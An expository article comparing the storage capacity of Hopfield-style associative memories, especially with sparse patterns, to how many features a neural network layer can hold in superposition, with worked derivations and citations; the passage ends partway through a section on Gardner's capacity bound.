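# Storage capacity of associative memories with sparse patterns, compared with the number of features in superposition

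## What are associative memory and superposition, and why compare them?

An associative memory returns a whole stored item when given a fragment or a damaged copy of it, whereas ordinary computer memory needs the item's address. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, gives the example of a bibliographic reference. Given "& Wannier, (1941)", the memory should return the full entry for a paper by Kramers and Wannier, and an ideal memory would do so even if the name were misspelled "Vannier".

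Superposition is a newer idea, from research on how trained neural networks work internally. A layer of such a network is in superposition when it represents more properties of the input than it has dimensions, which is possible only if the representations overlap. Since the 1980s, statistical physicists have had a theory of how many patterns an associative memory can hold. The question of how many properties a layer can represent in superposition looks very similar, so it is worth finding out how much of the older theory carries over.

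### The Hopfield network

The physicist John Hopfield described a network of N neurons, each either on or off. Every pair of neurons i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ, the same in both directions, and no neuron connects to itself. Each neuron updates at random moments. It adds up the states of all the others, each multiplied by the connecting weight, and turns on if the sum is above a threshold and off if it is below. Hopfield wrote on and off as 1 and 0. The example below uses +1 and −1 with a threshold of zero, which makes the arithmetic simpler and, he noted, amounts to a good choice of thresholds in his own version.

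Symmetric weights allow a definition of energy. If sᵢ is the current state of neuron i, the energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

The energy is low when neurons with a positive weight between them agree and neurons with a negative weight disagree. If one neuron changes its state by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by −Δsᵢ times that neuron's summed input. The update rule only moves a neuron towards the sign of its input, so Δsᵢ and the input have the same sign and the energy falls. Because there are finitely many states, the energy can't keep falling, and the network eventually reaches a fixed point, a state that no single update changes. *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (Krotov, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to a ball rolling downhill until it rests in a valley.

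To turn this into a memory, we have to put the valleys at the patterns we want to store. Hopfield did this with a Hebbian rule, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The weight wᵢⱼ is the sum of ξᵢξⱼ over all the stored patterns, where ξᵢ is the value of neuron i in a pattern. The weight between two neurons is therefore positive if they agree in most of the patterns and negative if they disagree in most of them.

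Six neurons and two patterns are enough to see it work. Let pattern A have neurons 1, 2 and 3 on, and pattern B neurons 1, 2 and 4:

A = (+1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1)
B = (+1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1)

Patterns A and B each contribute +1 or −1 to the weight between every pair of neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, so their weight is +2, as is the weight between neurons 5 and 6. Neurons 1 and 2 each have weight −2 with both neurons 5 and 6. Neurons 3 and 4 are opposed in both patterns, so their weight is also −2. The two contributions cancel for the other eight pairs, so their weights are zero.

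If we damage pattern A by switching neuron 1 off, neuron 1 receives +2 from neuron 2, which is on, and (−2)(−1) = +2 from each of neurons 5 and 6, which are off. The total is +6, so neuron 1 turns back on at its next update. Each of the other five neurons has an input of size 2 whose sign matches its current state, so none of them changes, whatever the order of updates. Turning neuron 1 back on lowers the energy from −2 to −14 and restores A.

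Storing a second pattern also changes the inputs at A. With only A stored, each neuron at A would receive an input of size 5 in the right direction, one unit from each of the other neurons. With B stored as well, the input rises to 6 at the four neurons where the patterns agree and falls to 2 at neurons 3 and 4, where they differ. This change is called crosstalk, the disturbance that other stored patterns add when one is read. Here it doesn't change any signs, but as more patterns are stored, the disturbances accumulate and eventually some neuron gets the wrong sign.

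Switching off neuron 3 in A instead has a less predictable result. Only neurons 1 and 2 remain on, so the state differs from both A and B by one neuron. Neurons 3 and 4 both receive +2. Whichever updates first turns on and then keeps the other off through the weight of −2, so the network ends at A or B by chance. This is a reasonable response to an ambiguous cue, and Hopfield saw the same thing in larger simulations. With 30 neurons and 5 random patterns, a cue with up to 5 wrong neurons led to the nearest stored pattern more than 90% of the time. With 12 wrong neurons, the figure was about 20%, twice the rate of guessing.

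Some valleys are not stored patterns. Switching every neuron between on and off leaves the energy unchanged, so the mirror image of each stored pattern is also a fixed point. When Hopfield started the 30-neuron network from random states, about 85% of runs ended in a stored pattern or a mirror image, about 5% ended very close to one, and 10% ended in stable states with no obvious meaning. Recall also failed badly above about 0.15 patterns per neuron, a limit that depends heavily on the kind of pattern.

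### Superposition and its toy model

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes the puzzle behind superposition, which is that a language model has only thousands of dimensions per layer yet seems to represent millions of distinct concepts. A layer's output on a given input is a list of numbers called the activation vector, and the layer's dimensions are the entries of that list.

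Some of the evidence for such large numbers comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an auxiliary network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the activation vectors of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet into sums of learned directions. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million directions. Roughly 65% of them were never active on a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), but nearly 12 million were, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. These directions are estimates of the model's features, and nobody has the true list to check them against. But they fit the starting assumption of the theory of superposition, that a model has a very large number of features and only a few are active at a time.

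*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave superposition its standard form. A feature is a property of the input, such as "the text is in French". The term is hard to define exactly, but the paper's working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. The layer represents each feature by a direction in its activation space, and the activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If the layer uses nearly perpendicular directions, one active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. When few features are active at once, the benefit of representing more features may outweigh this interference.

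Their toy model reduces this to a few lines. There are m features with values x₁ to xₘ. Each value is zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the m values into d numbers, h = Wx, and column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction of feature i. The readout then tries to recover the values with the same matrix transposed:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

The bias b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on features the experimenter marks as important.

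Multiplying out the readout for feature i, before the ReLU, gives

(Wᵢ·Wᵢ)xᵢ + Σ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ, with the sum over all j ≠ i.

The first term is the signal and the sum is crosstalk, here from other active features. When feature i is off, the ReLU removes negative crosstalk, and a negative bias lets it remove small positive crosstalk too by pushing it below zero. Without the ReLU, the trained model keeps the d most important features and drops the rest, however sparse they are. With the ReLU, it can keep more than d features when they are sparse. Elhage and colleagues found that a model with five features and two dimensions kept two features when all were constantly active, four when each was zero 80% of the time, and all five when each was zero 90% of the time. The four features were arranged in two opposed pairs, and the five as a pentagon.

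### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition stores two features in one dimension. The first is stored as +1 and the second as −1, so W = [1, −1] and h = x₁ − x₂, with no bias. The readout is ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this example for features that are either on or off, each independently on with probability p.

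| Active features | Probability | h | Readout | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | correct |
| First only | p(1 − p) | +1 | (1, 0) | correct |
| Second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | (0, 1) | correct |
| Both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | both missed |

The readout errs only when both features are active, because they cancel and leave h at zero, the same value as for an empty input. No readout can distinguish these two cases from h alone. With p = 0.05, both features are active on one input in 400. Giving the whole dimension to the first feature and always reporting the second as absent is wrong on one input in 20. The expected squared error is 2p² with sharing and p with a dedicated dimension, so sharing has the lower error whenever p is below one half.

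Sparsity alone doesn't achieve this. As Shi and colleagues point out, the best linear readout explains exactly half the variance of each feature at every value of p, because the two features contribute equally to h and a linear function of h cannot separate them. With the ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 95% at p = 0.05 and approaches 100% as p shrinks.

In the original toy model, the values vary in size, so in a collision h equals the difference between them instead of zero. Values of 0.9 and 0.4 give h = 0.5, and the readout gives 0.5 and 0. Elhage and colleagues trained many models of this size, varying the sparsity and the relative importance of the second feature. As these settings changed, the trained models switched abruptly between ignoring a feature and storing the two as opposites. A direct calculation of the error predicts the same boundaries.

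### Notation

In an associative memory, N is the number of neurons and P is the number of stored patterns. The coding level f is the fraction of neurons that are on in a pattern. A pattern with f = 1/2 is balanced, like A and B in the six-neuron example, and a pattern with small f is sparse. The load is P/N, and the capacity is the largest load at which retrieval still works.

The capacity of an associative memory depends on the error criterion used to decide whether it works. In the lecture slides *Associative memories*, Hsu (2025) counts a pattern as remembered if the network returns it exactly from any slightly corrupted copy. One could instead tolerate a few wrong neurons per pattern, or require that all P patterns be recalled perfectly at once.

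On the feature side, d is the number of dimensions and m the number of features. Each feature is active with probability p, so about k = pm are active at once. Readers who go to the sources should check the letters before comparing formulas, because papers on superposition swap m and d freely. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, use them in the sense given here, though with exactly k features active on each input. Others don't:

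| Quantity | Symbol | Elhage and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | m | n | d | m |
| Number of dimensions | d | m | m | d |
| Chance that a feature is active | p | 1 − S | p | k/m |

The memory literature varies as well. Krotov and colleagues write D for neurons and K for patterns, and Hsu writes d for neurons.

### The shared question

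Associative memory and superposition both raise the question of how many overlapping items a system of fixed size can keep apart when each item adds noise to the reading of the others. The items are patterns in a Hopfield network, where the noise comes from the other P − 1 patterns stored in the weights, and features in a layer with superposition, where it comes from the other features active on the same input. Each disturbance is usually small, because two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Hopfield called this "pseudoorthogonality" in 1982, and Elhage and colleagues wrote of "almost orthogonal" vectors in 2022. In both systems, the number of items is limited by how the small disturbances add up and how large a sum the threshold or the ReLU can suppress.

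Published work mostly makes this comparison in passing. The topics related to superposition that Elhage and colleagues discuss at length are compressed sensing (the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements), sparse coding and theories of how biological neurons encode information. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities called capacity, none of them from associative memory. Li and colleagues make the comparison more explicitly, but only in a sentence or two. They note that the choice of error criterion changes the capacity constants of associative memories, citing a 1987 analysis by McEliece and colleagues, and present their own geometry as an explanation of that difference for logic gates that read from superposed features.

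Other work comes close to making this comparison. *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) treated sums of random vectors as a memory with a retrieval accuracy and a capacity, five years before the toy model. *Storage and Learning phase transitions in the Random-Features Hopfield Model* (2023) studied Hopfield networks whose stored patterns are combinations of shared features. Anthropic's *superposition memorization and double descent* trained the toy model on small datasets, where it can store individual data points instead of features in superposition. Hopfield had features in mind from the start, but he expected them to be extracted before a pattern reached his network, which would then remember an object as a collection of its features.

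## Why do sparse patterns let a Hopfield network store more?

Recall in Hopfield's simulations broke down above about 0.15 patterns per neuron. Much of this limit comes from his use of balanced patterns, in which about half the neurons are active, because every such pattern adds crosstalk at every neuron. If only 1% of the neurons are active in each pattern, a given neuron is active in only about 1% of the patterns, and under a suitable learning rule the other 99% hardly disturb it. The network can then store many more patterns before crosstalk makes recall fail. The calculation below shows how many more, starting with balanced patterns.

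### Signal and crosstalk in the balanced case

Suppose a network has stored P random balanced patterns with the Hebbian rule. Write ξᵢ(μ) for the value, +1 or −1, of neuron i in pattern μ, and divide every weight by N, which keeps the numbers small without changing any neuron's decision. The overlap of the current state s with pattern μ is

m(μ) = (1/N) Σ ξⱼ(μ) sⱼ, summed over the neurons j.

It equals 1 for a perfect match and is close to 0 for an unrelated pattern. The input to neuron i is then

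hᵢ = ξᵢ(1) m(1) + Σ ξᵢ(μ) m(μ), with the sum over the other P − 1 patterns.

(Strictly, these overlaps exclude neuron i, because it has no connection to itself.) If the network is exactly in pattern 1, the first term is the signal, +1 or −1 with the correct sign, and the sum is the crosstalk. Each overlap in the sum is an average of N random signs, so it has mean zero and variance 1/N. There are P − 1 of them, so the crosstalk has a variance of about P/N.

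With many patterns, the crosstalk follows a bell curve, and a neuron takes the wrong value only if the crosstalk has the opposite sign to its stored value and is larger than 1. At 0.1 patterns per neuron, this threshold is 3.2 standard deviations from the mean, and about 0.08% of the neurons are wrong. At 0.2 patterns per neuron, it is only 2.2 standard deviations away, and about 1.3% are wrong.

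Feedback causes the breakdown, which doesn't show up in these numbers because the error rate rises smoothly. Once a few neurons have flipped, the state no longer matches pattern 1 perfectly, so the signal shrinks. The crosstalk also grows. If the state slightly resembles another pattern by chance, that pattern pushes every neuron a little towards itself, and neurons with inputs near zero flip to match it. The physics notes *Associative Memory and the Hopfield Model* show that each accidental overlap grows by a factor 1/(1 − C), where C is proportional to the density of neurons with inputs near zero. More crosstalk puts more neurons near zero, which raises C again.

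For the network to come to rest near pattern 1, the signal and the amplified crosstalk have to be consistent with each other. In the notes this requirement reduces to one equation,

P/N = ½ [erf(x)/x − (2/√π) e^(−x²)]².

Here x is the signal divided by √2 times the standard deviation of the crosstalk, and the error function erf(x) is the resulting overlap with pattern 1. The right-hand side is zero at x = 0, rises to a maximum of about 0.138 near x = 1.5, and then falls. The network therefore has a resting state close to the stored pattern at loads below 0.138, and none at loads above it. Just before that state disappears, the overlap is still about 0.97, so only 1.6% of the neurons are wrong.

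Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated this limit in the 1980s with the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered magnets. The method averages over random patterns by using several copies of the same network in the calculation.

### Stricter error criteria

At a capacity of 0.138, a small fraction of the neurons are wrong in every recalled pattern, or about 160 in a network of 10,000. If we allow no errors, the network can store fewer patterns, and we can estimate how many fewer from the bell curve.

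The chance that a given neuron goes wrong is about e^(−N/2P), ignoring a slowly varying factor. A pattern has N neurons, so its expected number of errors stays below one if N e^(−N/2P) < 1, which gives P < N/(2 ln N). If all P patterns have to be free of errors, NP neuron values must be right. P is nearly proportional to N, so NP is roughly N², and the bound falls to N/(4 ln N).

McEliece and colleagues (1987), in *The capacity of the Hopfield associative memory*, established both of these values rigorously with techniques from coding theory. The lecture notes by Kleinfeld (2005), in *Storage Capacity in Associative Networks for (Near) Perfect Recall*, set a similarly strict standard of one wrong neuron in one memory. For 10,000 neurons, the three criteria give:

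| Error criterion | Capacity in patterns | For N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A small fraction of wrong neurons | 0.138N | 1,380 |
| Most patterns exact | N/(2 ln N) | about 540 |
| All patterns exact | N/(4 ln N) | about 270 |

The two logarithmic counts also shrink relative to N as the network grows, so the capacity per neuron of a balanced network tends to zero under an exact criterion. This is consistent with the figure of 0.138, which is based on a more lenient criterion.

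### The rule for sparse patterns

Now let only a fraction f of the neurons be active in each pattern. Neurons are on (1) or off (0), so neurons that are off send nothing. Write ηᵢ(μ) for the state of neuron i in pattern μ. In *The enhanced storage capacity in neural networks with low activity level*, Tsodyks and Feigel'man (1988) used a Hebbian rule that subtracts the coding level from each activity before multiplying:

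wᵢⱼ = Σ (ηᵢ(μ) − f)(ηⱼ(μ) − f) / (N f(1 − f)), summed over the patterns μ.

A connection strengthens by nearly the full amount when both neurons are active, weakens slightly when only one is active, and strengthens by a tiny amount when both are inactive. To find the capacity, we put the network in pattern 1 and examine the input to one neuron i.

The signal comes from pattern 1's contribution to the weights. Each of the fN active senders contributes (ηᵢ(1) − f)(1 − f)/(N f(1 − f)), so the total is ηᵢ(1) − f. A neuron that should be on receives 1 − f and one that should be off receives −f, a gap of 1 at every coding level.

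Sparsity reduces the crosstalk. Another pattern μ in which neuron i is active contributes 1/(fN) times the sum of ηⱼ(μ) − f over the fN neurons that are on in pattern 1. Each term of that sum has mean zero and variance f(1 − f), so the sum has variance f²(1 − f)N. Multiplying by 1/(fN)² gives (1 − f)/N, or about 1/N when f is small. Neuron i is active in only about fP of the stored patterns, which together add a variance of about fP/N. Neuron i is off in far more patterns, but the rule multiplies their contributions by f instead of 1 − f, so together they add only f²P/N. The exact total is fP/N, compared with P/N for balanced patterns.

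We still have to choose a threshold θ and decide how many errors to tolerate. A sparse network has few active neurons and a great many inactive ones, so the main danger is that inactive neurons turn on by mistake. At f = 0.01, a false-activation rate of 1% would already produce as many wrong active neurons as right ones. False activations therefore have to be rarer than true ones, which means the chance that a single inactive neuron turns on must be below f. For small f the input to such a neuron is centred near zero, so this chance is about e^(−θ²N/2fP), and the condition becomes

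e^(−θ²N/2fP) < f, or P/N < θ²/(2f ln(1/f)).

The higher the threshold, the more patterns fit. It can't go above 1, because neurons that should be on would then usually stay off. It also can't be exactly 1, where half of them would. But at the capacity limit the crosstalk has variance 1/(2 ln(1/f)), which tends to zero as f does, so the threshold can creep up towards 1 as the patterns get sparser. This gives the limiting capacity

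P/N = 1/(2f ln(1/f)).

At f = 0.01 the formula gives about 11 patterns per neuron, nearly 80 times the balanced limit. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (Feng and Brunel, 2021) points out that, in the limit of small f, the formula also equals the most that any choice of weights could store. For balanced patterns, by contrast, the Hebbian rule, which simply adds up products, has a capacity of only 0.14, far below the maximum of 2.

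### Why the subtraction and the threshold matter

Chechik, Meilijson and Ruppin (1999) show in *Beyond Hebbian plasticity* that subtracting f from each activity matters even when f is close to zero. They examined a rule that adds ηᵢηⱼ − f² for each pattern. This rule makes the average weight zero, as any such rule must, but it does not subtract f from each activity separately.

Some neurons happen to appear in more patterns than others, which makes all their incoming weights stronger. The input to such a neuron is then too high whichever pattern the network recalls. Adding more neurons doesn't average this out, because all the weights are wrong in the same direction. The number of patterns that contain a given neuron varies by about √(fP), and each pattern above the average adds about f²N to the input, in units where the signal is fN. The error relative to the signal is therefore about √(f³P).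 It stays small only if P is well below 1/f³, however large N is. At f = 0.05, 1/f³ is 8,000.

Chechik and colleagues found this in calculations and simulations at f = 0.05, where the capacity stayed essentially bounded as the network grew. When they removed the correlation between a neuron's incoming weights, the capacity grew in proportion to N. The subtraction at the sending neuron is the important one, because ηⱼ − f averages to zero over the active neurons. The rule ηᵢ(ηⱼ − f) already has uncorrelated weights, and the full rule of Tsodyks and Feigel'man performs only slightly better than the other rules that share this property.

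Their paper is about biology, where there is no obvious way for a synapse to get the value of f. They propose that each neuron instead keeps the sum of its incoming weights at zero, by lowering all of them a little whenever one goes up. This turns the faulty rule into ηᵢ(ηⱼ − f) without f having to be supplied. One simulation applied a more biological version of this mechanism to a network of 1,000 neurons that had already stored 250 patterns at f = 0.1 with the plain Hebbian product. The overlap after recall was about 0.7 at first and rose gradually as the neurons adjusted their weights.

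The threshold must be chosen as carefully as the weights. A threshold of zero, which works for balanced patterns of +1 and −1, would almost equal the average input to a neuron that should be inactive, so crosstalk would switch on nearly half of those neurons. A threshold close to 1 would leave off many neurons that should be active. The best value depends on the coding level f, so a network tuned for one level can do badly at another.

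The benefit also depends on inactive neurons sending zero. If they sent −1, all N neurons would pass on crosstalk instead of only the fN active ones. Repeating the calculation gives a noise variance of P/N with a gap of 2 between the two inputs, so the noise no longer falls with f and most of the benefit is lost. *A Comparative Study of Sparse Associative Memories* (Gripon, Heusel and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier analysis of biased patterns of +1 and −1 in which the capacity decreases when the bias is strong.

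### About ln N active neurons

So far f has been small but fixed as N grows. The network can store the most patterns when f shrinks as N grows, with only about ln N neurons active in each pattern, so that f = (ln N)/N. In a network of a million neurons, about 14 are active at a time. The capacity formula then gives P of order (N/ln N)², which is far more patterns than neurons.

At this level of sparsity, the correlation problem disappears. The bound 1/f³ becomes (N/ln N)³, which is much larger than the number of patterns the network's other limits allow. The weights can therefore be simple sums, or even single bits, with nothing subtracted.

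The Willshaw network, proposed in 1969, uses single bits. The weight between two neurons is 1 if they are both active in at least one stored pattern, and 0 otherwise. Suppose every pattern has c active neurons. One pattern turns on a given weight with probability about c²/N², so after P patterns the fraction of weights that are on is

q = 1 − e^(−Pc²/N²).

To recall a pattern, the network turns on each neuron that has an on-weight from all c active neurons in the cue. The right neurons always pass this test, since the pattern itself switched on all of their connections. A wrong neuron passes only if all c of its weights happen to be on because of other patterns, which has probability about q^c. With roughly N wrong neurons, the expected number of false activations is Nq^c. Allowing one of them per pattern gives

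c = ln N/ln(1/q) and P = (N/c)² ln(1/(1 − q)).

A network of 1,000 neurons with 10 active per pattern can store about 6,900 patterns. At that load, half of the weights are on and recall activates about one extra neuron. The same number of neurons with real-valued weights would store 138 balanced patterns.

Gripon and colleagues proved a sharp version of this result for patterns in which each neuron is active independently with probability ln N/N. In a large network, a given stored pattern is almost surely stable if P is below 0.46 (N/ln N)² and almost surely unstable if P is above it. The constant 0.46 is −ln(1 − 1/e), as the formula above gives for c = ln N.

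Their retrieval rule turns on the neurons with the highest input. They also proved how much capacity the network loses under this rule when it has to complete damaged cues. When half of the active neurons are missing from the cue, the constant falls from 0.46 to about 0.15, because a wrong neuron now needs "on" weights from only half as many active neurons to be turned on. They also found a different limit, at about 2 ln(ln N) times (N/ln N)² patterns, above which so many weights are on that the network accepts a completely new random pattern as a stored one. For realistic sizes, ln(ln N) is between 2 and 3, so this limit is only moderately far above the point where recall fails.

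Amari (1989) studied the same regime with weights that count how many patterns contain both neurons, rather than weights that are only on or off. This network needs a threshold proportional to ln N. No weight is negative, so without a threshold the inputs would typically activate every neuron, as Löwe and Vermet (2026) note in *On Associative Neural Networks for Sparse Patterns with Large Capacities*. Gripon and colleagues proved that, with a suitable threshold, P can reach at least 0.135 (N/ln N)² and no more than 0.46 (N/ln N)². Amari gave each pattern exactly ln N active neurons and expected the network to do much worse if the number varied randomly. Gripon and colleagues' proof covers the random case and shows that capacity still grows on the order of (N/ln N)².

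As in the balanced case, the capacity can depend on whether one pattern or every pattern must be stable. The theorems here concern a given stored pattern. Löwe and Vermet also define a capacity that requires all stored patterns to be stable at once. It can never be larger than the capacity for a given pattern, and they make no claim about its value.

All of these results assume random patterns that use every neuron about equally often. Natural data are rarely like this. Sacouto and Wichert (2023), in *Competitive Learning to Generate Sparse Representations for Associative Memory*, measured how often each pixel is on in two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. The pixels were on too often, and some were on far more often than others. Sacouto and Wichert therefore had to train a separate network to convert the images into suitable codes. Its neurons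 are divided into groups, each group receives input from one part of the image, and only one neuron per group is active at a time. The training penalizes neurons that are active too often, so that all of them end up in use.

### Bits per synapse

A sparse pattern is easier to store partly because there is less in it. A pattern with coding level f contains about N·H(f) bits of information, where

H(f) = −f log₂ f − (1 − f) log₂(1 − f).

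A balanced pattern has one bit per neuron. At f = 0.01, H(f) is 0.081, so a pattern over 10,000 neurons contains about 810 bits instead of 10,000. To compare networks fairly, we can multiply the number of patterns by the information in each and divide by the N² connections, or synapses. This gives

I = (P/N)·H(f) bits per synapse.

For balanced patterns at the limit, I is about 0.14, or slightly less if we allow for the wrong neurons. For sparse patterns, H(f) is close to f ln(1/f)/ln 2. Multiplying by the capacity 1/(2f ln(1/f)) cancels both f and the logarithm:

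I = 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.72 bits per synapse.

As f shrinks, the number of patterns per neuron grows without limit, but the information per synapse levels off at about five times its value for balanced patterns. Most of the increase in the pattern count therefore comes from each pattern carrying less information.

The same calculation for a large Willshaw network gives ln(1/q) ln(1/(1 − q))/ln 2 bits per synapse. This is largest when half of the weights are on (q = 1/2), where it equals ln 2, or about 0.69 bits. Each weight is a single bit, so the network uses 69% of the storage in its weight matrix. Sacouto and Wichert give the same figure in their summary of the derivation. The best number of active neurons is then about log₂ N, which is more than ln N. With ln N active neurons, more patterns fit but each carries less information, and the total is 0.66 bits per synapse.

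Palm calculated in 1980 that a 100 by 100 matrix of on/off weights can hold more than 6,500 bits in associations, and that a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix can hold more than 688,000. But the figure of 0.69 bits per weight also depends on how errors are counted. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, trace it to studies of a network with no feedback, in which every pattern has the same number of active neurons and there may be about as many false activations as true ones. Requiring every stored pattern to be exact lowers the capacity, as it did for balanced patterns.

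### How slowly the limit arrives

The formula 1/(2f ln(1/f)) holds in the limit as f goes to zero, but real coding levels are above zero. Feng and Brunel cite an estimate of about 1% for the human medial temporal lobe, a brain area involved in memory. When they solved the full equations at f = 0.01, the Hebbian capacity was around a third of the upper bound over all possible weights.

The derivation above already contains the reason. It assumed a threshold close to 1, but at f = 0.01 the limiting formula implies crosstalk with a standard deviation of 0.33. With that much noise, a threshold near 1 would lose almost half of the neurons that should be on. The threshold has to come down, and the capacity falls with its square. The corrected formula is

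P/N ≈ θ²/(2f ln(1/f)),

where the best threshold θ solves

2θ² ln(1/(1 − θ))/(1 − θ)² = ln(1/f).

(Their own version is for on/off weights, with π in place of the 2 in the first formula.) The logarithm on the right grows so slowly that θ hardly moves. Working the two formulas out for a few coding levels gives:

| Coding level f | P/N in the limiting formula | Best threshold θ | Corrected P/N | Corrected bits per synapse |
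|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 0.61 | 4.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 72 | 0.65 | 30 | 0.34 |
| 0.000001 | 36,000 | 0.70 | 18,000 | 0.38 |

Even with one neuron in a million active, the corrected capacity is only half the limiting value, so the 0.72 bits per synapse are mainly of theoretical interest. At coding levels a network might use, the rule stores a little over 0.3 bits per synapse, more than twice the balanced figure. At f = 0.01, a network of 10,000 neurons can store about 40,000 sparse patterns, compared with 1,380 balanced ones.

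Feng and Brunel tested the full equations by simulating a network of 4,000 neurons at f = 0.02. They started the network in each stored pattern, let it run until it stopped changing, and measured its overlap with that pattern. They averaged the overlaps over the patterns and repeated the procedure for five independent sets. With the threshold that maximises capacity, about 0.6 at this coding level, the overlaps agreed well with the theory.

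They ran the same test on a network that keeps only the sign of each weight after learning. This clipping acts like random noise added to the weights, raising the crosstalk variance by a factor of π/2. The capacity in the sparse limit falls by the same factor, to 1/(πf ln(1/f)), and in the simulated network it fell by a factor of about 1.5. Reducing each weight from a real number to one bit therefore lowers the number of patterns the network can store by only about a third. For balanced patterns, the capacity falls by a similar proportion, from 0.14 to 0.10.

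However, the synapse has to keep a precise running total during learning and round it off only at the end. If the weights are on or off throughout, and each pattern can only flip some of them as it arrives, a network can hold at most about √N balanced patterns. Later work that Feng and Brunel cite showed that sparse patterns avoid this limit, storing on the order of one bit per synapse with such weights when f is about ln N/N.

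Apart from the slow correction for f, capacity also approaches its predicted limit slowly as the network grows. For networks with on/off weights and about ln N active neurons, Dubreuil and colleagues compared the formulas for infinite size with simulations of up to tens of thousands of neurons. When each pattern was presented only once, the capacity was between 20% and 40% of the predicted limit. They also found that the bell curve used in the derivation for sparse patterns is a poor approximation here. The input to a neuron is a count over a handful of active neurons, and the calculation depends on the rare cases in which nearly all of those weights are on. In their simulations, the bell curve overestimated the chance of correct recall, while a binomial distribution matched it. So the square law (N/ln N)² still holds at ln N active neurons, but its constant has to come from a calculation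 like the one for the Willshaw network.

### Graded activity

The patterns so far have been binary, but real neurons fire at graded rates, and features in a neural network also take graded values. In *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, Treves and Rolls (1991) repeated the capacity calculation for threshold-linear neurons. Such a neuron is silent when its input is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it responds in proportion to the excess, like a ReLU with a bias.

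The capacity law for sparse patterns also holds for graded firing rates. If sparseness is measured by a quantity a, which for on/off patterns equals the fraction f of active neurons, the capacity grows in proportion to 1/(a ln(1/a)) as a becomes small, and the information per synapse depends only weakly on a. The exact distribution of firing rates and form of the Hebbian rule have fairly limited effects, except that a nonlinear learning rule applied to graded patterns distorts the stored rates and markedly reduces the information retrieved.

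Treves and Rolls also compared three kinds of wiring: a network in which every neuron connects to every other, a series of layers without feedback, and a network with very few random connections per neuron. When patterns are not sparse, the fully connected network stores noticeably fewer patterns than the others for the same number of connections per neuron, because of the feedback that causes the collapse at 0.138. This disadvantage disappears as the patterns get sparser. The capacity then depends on the number of connections per neuron and on the sparseness, and hardly at all on whether the network has feedback.

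## What is the most that any choice of weights could store?

The capacities given so far are for networks whose weights follow a fixed rule, usually a Hebbian one. Another rule might store more, and testing rules one at a time would never establish the limit. In *The space of interactions in neural network models* (1988), Elizabeth Gardner instead fixed the patterns and asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would store them. Once that fraction reaches zero, no learning rule can store the patterns.

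### One neuron at a time

Take balanced patterns of +1 and −1 again. A pattern is a fixed point if every neuron receives an input with the same sign as its stored value. Gardner required the input to have the right sign with some room to spare:

ξᵢ(μ) Σ wᵢⱼ ξⱼ(μ) / √N > κ, for every neuron i and every pattern μ.

The number κ is the margin. Doubling all the weights would double the left-hand side without changing any neuron's output, so the margin is meaningful only once we fix the size of the weights. Gardner set the sum of the squared weights into each neuron to N, which places each neuron's weight vector on a sphere.

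With κ = 0, a pattern only has to be a fixed point, and one wrong neuron might be enough to prevent its recall. A positive margin protects against damage. Flipping 1% of the neurons changes the left-hand side by a random amount, typically about 0.2, so a neuron with a margin of 0.5 will usually still take the correct value. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, cites several studies in which patterns with larger margins could be recalled from more heavily damaged cues.

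The weights into neuron i appear only in the conditions for neuron i. If wᵢⱼ and wⱼᵢ can differ, choosing the weights therefore splits into N separate problems, one for each neuron. Each neuron can be treated as a perceptron, a single neuron that must give a prescribed output for each of P inputs. However, without symmetric weights there is no Hopfield energy, and so no guarantee that the network settles into a stable state.

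The Gardner volume V is the fraction of the sphere on which all P conditions hold for one neuron. With two inputs and no margin, the sphere is a circle, and each pattern's condition holds on the half of it on one side of a line through the centre. Each further pattern shortens the remaining arc, leaves it unchanged or removes it. The same is true in N dimensions, with hyperplanes in place of lines.

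### Cover's count

At zero margin, we can find the capacity by counting, as Thomas Cover did in 1965. Let C(P, N) be the number of ways a perceptron with N weights can assign outputs to P inputs. This is also the number of regions into which P hyperplanes through the origin cut the space of weights, because all the weight vectors in one region give the same outputs.

Now add one more hyperplane. It splits some of the existing regions in two and misses the rest. The regions it splits leave a trace on the new hyperplane, where the other P − 1 hyperplanes cut out regions in a space with one dimension fewer. Hence

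C(P, N) = C(P − 1, N) + C(P − 1, N − 1).

In *On the capacity of neural networks*, Cruciani (2022) derives the same recurrence from planes that separate points. For P patterns and N weights, its solution is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients "P − 1 choose k" for k from 0 to N − 1. With two weights and three patterns, this gives 6 of the 8 possible assignments, one for each arc that three lines through the center make on a circle. With four patterns, it gives 8 of 16.

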